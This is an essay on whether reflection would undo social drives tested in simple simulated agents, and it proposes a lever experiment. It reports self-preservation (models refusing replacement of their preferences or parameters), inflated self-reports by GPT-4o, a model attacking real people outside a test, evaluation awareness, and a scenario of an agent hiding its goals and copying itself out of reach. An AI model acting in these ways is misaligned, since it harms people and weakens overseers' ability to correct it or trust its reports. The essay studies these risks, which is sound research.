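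### Approving of oneself

Anthropic has written a "constitution" describing the character it wants its Claude models to have, and asked the models what they think of it. *Section 7*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the results for four models that each answered 25 times. Mythos Preview endorsed the document in its opening sentence every time. Opus 4.6 also endorsed it consistently, after working through some tensions. Sonnet 4.6 endorsed it in 48 per cent of its answers, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 16 per cent.

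Every answer from Mythos Preview also pointed out that it is circular to ask a model to evaluate the document it was trained on. The same problem arises with the citizens of *Brave New World*, who were conditioned to approve of their society. Pointing out the circularity doesn't remove it, because training could have produced that remark as easily as the model's endorsement of the document.

A model's attitude to changing its values may depend on what it takes itself to be. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), their current running process or their preferences. The statements contained no wishes or value judgements. The models then read about a maintainer who proposed to end one of these things without affecting the model's performance,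 and chose whether to approve the proposal.

Models that had learned to identify with their preferences rejected having them replaced 24 percentage points more often than the original models did. The increase was 45 points for models that identified with their parameters and 8 points for those that identified with a goal. Most of these models became more willing to give up the things they had not learned to identify with, so resistance did not increase generally. Those that identified with their parameters accepted deletion in 74 per cent of answers if an identical copy took over, compared with 18 per cent if the replacement was an unrelated model.

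According to the theorems on self-modification, whether an agent keeps its goal depends on how it scores the future. Hao and Ho's result suggests that an agent's idea of itself can also matter, even without a new goal. However, their models chose options in written scenarios where nothing was actually going to be deleted, and people's answers about hypothetical sacrifices are often a poor guide to what they would do.

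### Rewriting oneself

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let models edit their own system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation about how to behave. Six models from 2024 and 2025 started with an empty prompt. In each round, a model could draft a new version, hold test conversations with it, adopt it, or declare itself finished. In some runs the model was told to become better, in others to become happier, and in others it was given no goal. Each model did nine runs, normally of up to 20 rounds.

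Afterwards Stroganov had the models compare answers written under an adopted prompt with answers written under the one before it, without knowing which was which. The last column covers a sample of changes from the runs that aimed at improvement:

| Model | Runs it chose to end | Drafts it rejected | New answers better / worse / no clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
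| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 rounds. The model repeatedly reported great advances, one of which mostly replaced adjectives, such as "innovative" with "pioneering". The blind test found no detectable difference in its answers. The model often gave opinions of itself, but they had almost no effect on what it did. The two Claude models looked more like agents with standards because they rejected most of their own drafts, but most of their measured improvement came from the first prompt they wrote.

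Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model, usually from the first version. Without an assigned goal, no prompt contained words for domination or deception. But in 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped all its terms for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. One Sonnet run with happiness as its goal ended with an eight-word prompt that began "Truth over performance."

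The happiness runs are the most relevant to social drives. When the aim was improvement, 99 per cent of prompts mentioned the user (the person the model serves), compared with 31 per cent when the aim was the model's own happiness. This drop resembles Sanyal's agent turning off its concern for its partner, though here the change was only in the wording of the prompts. Some of the Claude prompts still referred to thinking together with somebody, and Stroganov did not test whether any model had become less helpful.

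Editing a self-description may also be a weak way to change an agent that remembers. In a small experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026), a model received a new description that made it decisive and sparing with caveats, and it built up memories while using that description. Restoring the original, more careful description did not restore the original behaviour, because the memories kept the new habits going. Agents in *MicroVerse* (2026) also rewrote their own identity profiles, in a simulated world of 25 agents where survival depended on water. Of the 111 new rules they set themselves, 27 were about self-deception, a focus that may come more from the model's training than from the water shortage. The pilot used one model and a small number of runs.

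These agents can criticise themselves and have some means of changing. The smoker also acts on her disapproval. It makes her choose the cinema over the pub, and if she stopped disapproving she would go to the pub. To test for this in a model, researchers would have to change its opinion of a motive and see whether it then acted on that motive less. Højmark and colleagues changed a belief and measured actions, but the belief was about what the grader wanted. Hao and Ho changed how models described themselves, but measured stated choices rather than actions. Together the two studies come close to this test, but neither shows a model restraining a motive because it thinks the motive is bad.

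### Would a brain-like AGI reason in the same way?

Byrnes would expect little of this to carry over to brain-like AGI, which he thinks would be a different kind of AI with a quite different disposition. He thinks language models get their abilities mainly from imitating people. On his account, a woman who writes that she is ashamed of wanting a cigarette feels that shame largely because of Approval Reward. A language model can learn to write the same sentence from other people's examples without having that drive. What it writes about its motives could then sound thoroughly human without being evidence of which drives would lead an agent to reflect that way. Because the model has no sympathy drive, researchers can't strengthen or remove one to find out.

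A person who concludes that she has been unkind may be changed for good by the thought, but a language model's conclusions normally disappear when the conversation ends, unless somebody saves them as notes or trains the model on them. Byrnes doubts that repeatedly training a model on its own conclusions would work for long, because the model would lock in its mistakes and build more mistakes on them. Others reply that it might work if people or experiments checked the conclusions first. If Byrnes is right, language models are a poor place to look for the slow drift in values that worries him most.

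The opposing argument is that language-model agents are the only artificial agents in which anyone can now study reflection. A programmer can vary a grid-world agent's drives, but the agent has no opinions about them. People do have opinions about their drives, but a researcher can't make two identical copies of a person, give them opposite beliefs about what earns approval, and count how often each breaks a promise. Language models also don't learn only by imitation. The tendency to side with the grader grew during reinforcement learning, after the model had already learned from human text.

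That finding is the most likely to carry over, because Byrnes's theory predicts something similar. If reward makes whatever an agent was just thinking of seem good, and the agent can think about its grader, the thought that comes to seem good would often be "the grader will like this". A brain-like AGI that understood what triggered its approval drive might likewise come to want the trigger, and its behaviour would then depend on its beliefs about the drive as well as on the drive itself.

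The pleasant values in Stroganov's prompts are much less likely to carry over. When he asked five of the models about their values without self-editing, each model's answers resembled its own later prompts more than other models' prompts. The values apparently came from training rather than reflection. In Byrnes's view, a brain-like AGI could read the same books and still not want to be kind.

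## What can tests without reflection still establish, and how could reflection be added?

Some simulation results depend only on the reward function, while others also depend on how the agent makes decisions. A drive that rewards an agent for walking in circles will still do so when the agent can think about its drives. But if an agent with a certain drive feeds its hungry partner, an agent with the same drive that could reflect might decide differently.

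### Results that should survive

A simulation can show that a program can compute a proposed drive and that an agent can learn from it. Yoshida and Man's agents, for example, learned to share food with a partner whose hunger they had to infer from its outward expression. This is still possible whatever a later agent thinks about its drives.

The result is modest, though, because the expression consisted of only five numbers, and human faces are harder to read. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers three ways to give an AGI concepts of human feelings that its reward function could use. The AGI could have human-like emotions and learn to recognise them in others. Programmers could let it watch many videos of people, then look inside it for the concepts it had formed and label them. Or they could write the concepts by hand, which he suspects makes no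 sense. A detailed model of human emotions and moods would help with all three, but nobody has one. A drive that works in a small simulated world may therefore be very hard to build for the real one, for reasons unrelated to reflection.

Tests without reflection should also still reveal faults in a reward function. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained their reward network on too little data, it gave high scores to certain loops. Any agent that learned from that network would have the same incentive to loop, and a cleverer agent should find it sooner. Byrnes gives another example in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), from the boat-racing game Coast Runners. An agent ignored the race and collected points by spinning in circles while on fire, and one such run is enough to show that the scoring is wrong.

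### Results that may not

Researchers learn much less when no run reveals a fault. Suppose they run an agent 100 times and it never finds a way round its sympathy. If the chance of finding one were 3 per cent per run, all 100 runs would still fail to find one about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048). The result is therefore consistent with a risk of up to about 3 per cent per run. This estimate applies only to agents of the same kind with the same moves, so it wouldn't cover an agent that could also block its own camera.

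A drive's strength is also an unreliable predictor of behavior, since stronger sympathy may not make an agent help if it can look away instead. A reader of *Reward Function Design: a starter pack* (2025) asked Byrnes whether simulations with many agents could be used to search for good reward functions. He replied that searching is useless in a "snake pit", his term for a set of reward functions that all lead to dangerous agents. He thinks theorists first have to find a set that contains some good ones.

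After that, Byrnes would want data about how strong a drive should be. People differ in the strength of their innate drives, and he thinks that almost any drive causes serious psychological trouble at either extreme. He wouldn't know how to guess a good strength between them without trying different ones. A simulation might find a strength that works for the simulated agents, but agents with more ways of responding to the drive could need a different one.

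Helping may also stop long after a test ends. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes imagines a demigod called Ev who designs the first humans and wants them to pass on their genes. She gives them hunger, pain and other drives, which she adjusts by watching groups of people in Africa 100,000 years ago. When she returns in 2025, people who dislike their hunger are taking Ozempic. Others take Adderall because they dislike how their attention works, or use hormonal contraception.

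Ev's test subjects could presumably reflect about as well as we can. They already had a few drugs and methods of contraception, so Ev had some inkling of what might happen, but people took thousands of years to invent effective ones. A test on reflective simulated agents would therefore still miss a good deal if the agents couldn't act on their opinions of their drives. A useful test also has to give them ways to change a drive, including ways that are easier than any available now.

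### Could reflection repair a fault?

A drive that fails a test could also work in an agent that can think about it. Byrnes points out that some people not only avoid addictive drugs but also change their rewards to match what they already want. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks their effect. A researcher who had studied the same reward function only in simple agents might have predicted that anyone who could get an addictive drug would end up taking it.

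When a simulation reveals a fault, a reflective agent with the same drive might not act on that drive, but it would need some other source of information. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's looping agent had none, so thinking harder would not have helped it much.

The agent would also repair only what it saw as a fault. Byrnes uses the drug example to warn programmers that agents which edit their own reward functions are hard to predict. An agent that can remove a craving for loops can also remove an inconvenient sympathy. Researchers who reject a drive that reflection would have repaired lose some time trying another design. If they accept a drive in the hope that the agent will repair it, and it doesn't, they may not get another try. It is therefore reasonable to take faults in a simulation seriously, even though reflection would remove some of them.

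### A proposed experiment

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that keeps an agent's social drives fixed and adds the abilities involved in reflection one at a time. Several researchers have done part of this, but none of them varied how well an agent could reflect on a fixed social drive. Leike and colleagues gave agents a flask of whisky that changed how they behaved, Stroganov let language models rewrite their own instructions, and Højmark and colleagues gave copies of one model opposite beliefs about what its grader rewarded.

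The following is a proposal for such an experiment. It could use a small world like Sanyal's, in which one agent has food and its partner is often hungry. The researchers would choose perhaps 20 settings of the agent's drives, with sympathy of various strengths. Some would respond only to a partner in view and others to what the agent believes about an absent one. For each setting, the researchers would train ordinary agents and record whether they help. They would then train agents with the same drives and some of these abilities:

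- A readable self-model. The agent can observe how strong its sympathy is, and can look up how much distress it would feel in a given situation.
- A lever that weakens its sympathy, at a price.
- Foresight. The agent can predict how it would feel and act after pulling the lever, without having to pull it first.
- A standard for judging its drives, separate from the distress they cause.

An agent can't have foresight about a lever it lacks or judge a drive it doesn't represent. This leaves three possibilities for the lever (none, lever, lever with foresight) and three for self-knowledge (none, self-model, self-model with a standard), which makes nine versions of the agent. Training each version 30 times in each of 20 settings takes 9 × 20 × 30 = 5,400 runs. Because the worlds are tiny, that is a lot for one laptop but not for a university computing cluster.

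The lever should tempt the agent in some conditions and not in others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent will meet its hungry partner *n* times. At each meeting, helping carries a penalty of 3 and watching carries a penalty of 10. Pulling the lever carries a single penalty of 12 and cuts the agent's sympathy to a tenth, so that watching then carries a penalty of only 1. If the agent counts the distress it will actually feel, its totals are:

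Help every time: 3*n*

Pull the lever, then watch: 12 + *n*

The lever is the better choice if *n* is more than 6. An agent that expects five meetings will help at all of them, for a total of 15 instead of 17. If it expects ten, it will pull the lever and let its partner go hungry, for a total of 22 instead of 30. An agent that judges the future by its present sympathy would count pulling the lever as 12 + 10*n*, and would never do it. So a drive could pass a simulation with five meetings even though some agents would abandon it in a simulation with ten.

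Researchers should also vary the penalty for pulling the lever. The agent that counts only the distress it will feel would accept any penalty below 2*n*, which is 20 for ten meetings. The largest penalty it accepts measures how much it gains by losing its sympathy. In Ev's story, the inventors of new drugs have been lowering the equivalent penalty.

### What to measure

The main measure would be how often the added abilities reverse a conclusion. The researchers could pass a drive setting if agents relieve their partner's hunger at least 80 per cent of the time. They should count every time the partner is hungry, including when the agent has kept away.

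Suppose 12 of the 20 settings pass with ordinary agents. When the agents have all four abilities, 5 of those 12 fail, and 2 of the 8 that failed before now pass. The abilities have reversed 7 of 20 conclusions, or 35 per cent. Some of these reversals might be due to luck, since a setting that scores 81 per cent in one set of runs can easily score 79 in the next. The researchers should train the ordinary agents a second time, with new random numbers, and see how many conclusions change. If only one does, luck accounts for about 5 of the 35 percentage points. They should also count the two kinds of reversal separately, because the five new failures support the worry about simulations, while in the two new passes the abilities fixed a failure.

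Other controls would show what caused the change. Some agents should get a self-model filled with meaningless numbers, to test whether extra inputs alone disrupt learning. Others should get a lever that carries the usual penalty but isn't connected to anything. The theory of self-modification suggests the disconnected lever, because Everitt and colleagues note that an agent whose only available utility function is its current one is just a standard agent.

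If an agent never touches the lever, it may value its sympathy or it may not understand levers. A second lever could separate these explanations. Suppose all the agents stumble in a random direction on one move in five, and the second lever cures the stumbling. Any agent that understood this lever should pull it, whatever it thinks of sympathy, because it would then get more of whatever it wants. An agent that cures its stumbling but leaves its sympathy alone gives some evidence that it wants to keep its sympathy.

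Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compared their agent with a "frozen" copy and an "oracle", and both comparisons would be useful in this test. The frozen copy would stop learning when the lever appeared, and the oracle's sympathy would be impossible to weaken. The difference between the oracle and the other agents would show how much the lever mattered. In one of Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's hand-picked grids, every version of the agent did as well as possible, so that grid could not show whether the internal reward helped. A world in which helping is very easy would have the same problem.

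### Which results would count?

The worry would gain support if drives that passed with ordinary agents failed much more often when the lever worked than when it was disconnected. The support would be stronger if agents with several different standards gave up their sympathy, and if those with foresight did so before trying the lever. If agents with a self-model but no lever learned to stay away from their partners more often than agents with a meaningless self-model, that would be evidence that agents can suppress a drive without modifying themselves.

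If the agents used the stumbling lever competently and most conclusions still stayed the same, that would be evidence against the worry. If the agents ignored both levers, the result would not be reassuring, because the experiment would have failed to give them the ability it was supposed to test.

The result would probably depend on the standard by which the agents judge a change to themselves. The theorems on self-modification already imply that agents judging by their future feelings will accept changes that agents judging by their present goals will refuse. If the experiment only confirmed this, researchers would know that their code worked, but they would still have to find out which standard a brain-like AGI would acquire.

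The experiment would also provide little evidence about value reflection. An agent in a grid can weaken its concern for its partner, but it can't ask whether its partner is really a person, or whether it helps its partner out of love or habit. Researchers could replace the part of the agent that judges drives with a language model, which can generate such questions. But opinions about sympathy in its training text would influence the model's output, and those opinions might have nothing to do with the drives under test.

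### Building in the answer

The programmer has to write the standard the agents use to judge their drives, and this choice can decide the result in advance. If the standard is that the partner's hunger always matters, the agents will keep their sympathy because the programmer told them to.

One remedy is to write several standards for judging sympathy and see which conclusions hold under all of them. The first could judge sympathy by what it does for the partner, the second by how other agents would regard an agent that has it, and the third by the agent's own learned values. The third is closest to what Byrnes expects of a brain-like AGI. He adds that reward corrects learned values only after the agent has carried out a plan, which is too late if the plan was to edit the reward function.

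To test learned values fairly, the researchers would first train an agent to help in a world without levers. They would then let it watch another agent pull the lever, so that it learned what the lever did without feeling the effect. They would record its first decision about the lever, because an agent that pulls it a hundred times during training and gradually comes to like the result has learned from reward in the usual way and has not used its foresight. The programmers would still decide how the agent learns from watching others, but not how it judges sympathy.

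Researchers can also build in an answer by accident. If they keep adjusting a drive until reflective agents stop abandoning it, it may suit only those agents and that lever. They should set aside some worlds, some standards and at least one learning algorithm until they finish adjusting the drive, then test it once on these.

### Abilities that appear late

Small agents may be too limited to show the effect. Suppose the lever's price is 12, pulling it saves 2 per meeting, and agents can plan one, three, five or seven meetings ahead. The first three never pull the lever because it would save them at most 10, but the fourth pulls it because it would save 14. A researcher who tested only the first three would see perfect behaviour at every level of ability and no trend.

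The trend would have been visible in the highest prices that the four agents would accept, which rise steadily (2, 6, 10 and 14) long before any agent stops helping at the original price. This is a good reason to measure how close an agent is to giving up a drive as well as whether it does so. However, the numbers are so regular because the example is simple. An agent might also become able to do something new, such as building a successor without the drive, and nobody could predict that from a series of lever prices.

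### Agents that recognise a test

An agent in a grid does not know it is being tested, but a more capable agent may. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test. If such an agent keeps its sympathy, the reason may be that it values the sympathy or that it has guessed what the researchers hope to see.

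A model can notice that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that developers mostly report whether models notice tests, rather than how noticing affects their behaviour. According to cheema, Anthropic found that in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2's internal activity connected awareness of a test to some concrete choice. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

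The proposed experiment could measure this directly if the agents were language models. Researchers could train one copy on documents that describe the simulated world as closely watched, and another on documents that say nobody looks at it. If the second copy weakens its sympathy more often, the difference is an estimate of how much of the agents' good behavior depends on being watched. The estimate would be too low if both copies suspected the documents were part of a test.

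Bad behaviour is informative even when the agent believes nothing is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people outside the cybersecurity test it was taking. In reconstructions of the test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such conduct as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An agent that pulls the lever and explains that its partner is only a program should therefore count as having given up its sympathy.

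### The limits of trial and error

The cycle of trial and error that Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop" works well on the burning boat. The programmers can add rewards for passing points along the course and start over.

Byrnes thinks the loop becomes dangerous because an agent that is very good at planning can plan around it. An agent that expects its programmers to switch it off or edit it will plan for that, just as somebody who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch. It might hide what it wants until it has copied itself somewhere they can't reach. Until then, the programmers would see a well-behaved agent and have no reason to change anything. Byrnes has no measurements showing at what level of ability this would begin.

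If he is right, researchers should do the lever experiment on agents that are too weak to resist correction. But those agents may also be too weak to reflect in the way that matters, and nobody knows whether there is a comfortable range of ability in which agents can reflect that way but can't resist correction. Byrnes favours testing before release but doubts that it can give high confidence. He has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can observe his own mind, yet he has almost no idea what humanity will be like in the distant future. He thinks supervision after release could make a big difference, since programmers needn't leave an AGI alone for 100,000 years, as Ev did with her humans. But he is sceptical that people could keep up with an AGI that was constantly working out new ideas.

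In the *Notes*, he says that a finished plan would need a list of its assumptions and a way to test each one in advance. He hasn't written the list, but his discussion contains several candidates, and simple agents are more useful for some than for others:

| Assumption | What simple agents could show | What would need reflective agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy still works if the programmers leave out spite | Whether agents without spite still recognise and respond to distress | Probably little |
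| Sympathy responds to people and not to teddy bears | Whether the drive reacts to the right things | Whether an agent redraws the boundary to suit itself |
| An agent can learn honesty before it learns to seem honest | Which of the two appears first in training | Whether it takes pride in honesty and protects it |
| An agent would choose to keep its drives | Almost nothing | Nearly the whole question |

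Byrnes himself has doubts about the first three. He suspects an agent may need a little spite to understand spiteful people. He also thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because other people react immediately to how someone comes across. Simple simulations could begin to test both ideas now.

The second assumption is hard to test in a simulation because the agent's partner is also a program. Byrnes warns that an AI could emerge from such tests compassionate towards other AIs but indifferent to humans. Researchers could check for this by including some partners that people control and seeing whether agents that learned to feed program-controlled partners also feed the human-controlled ones.
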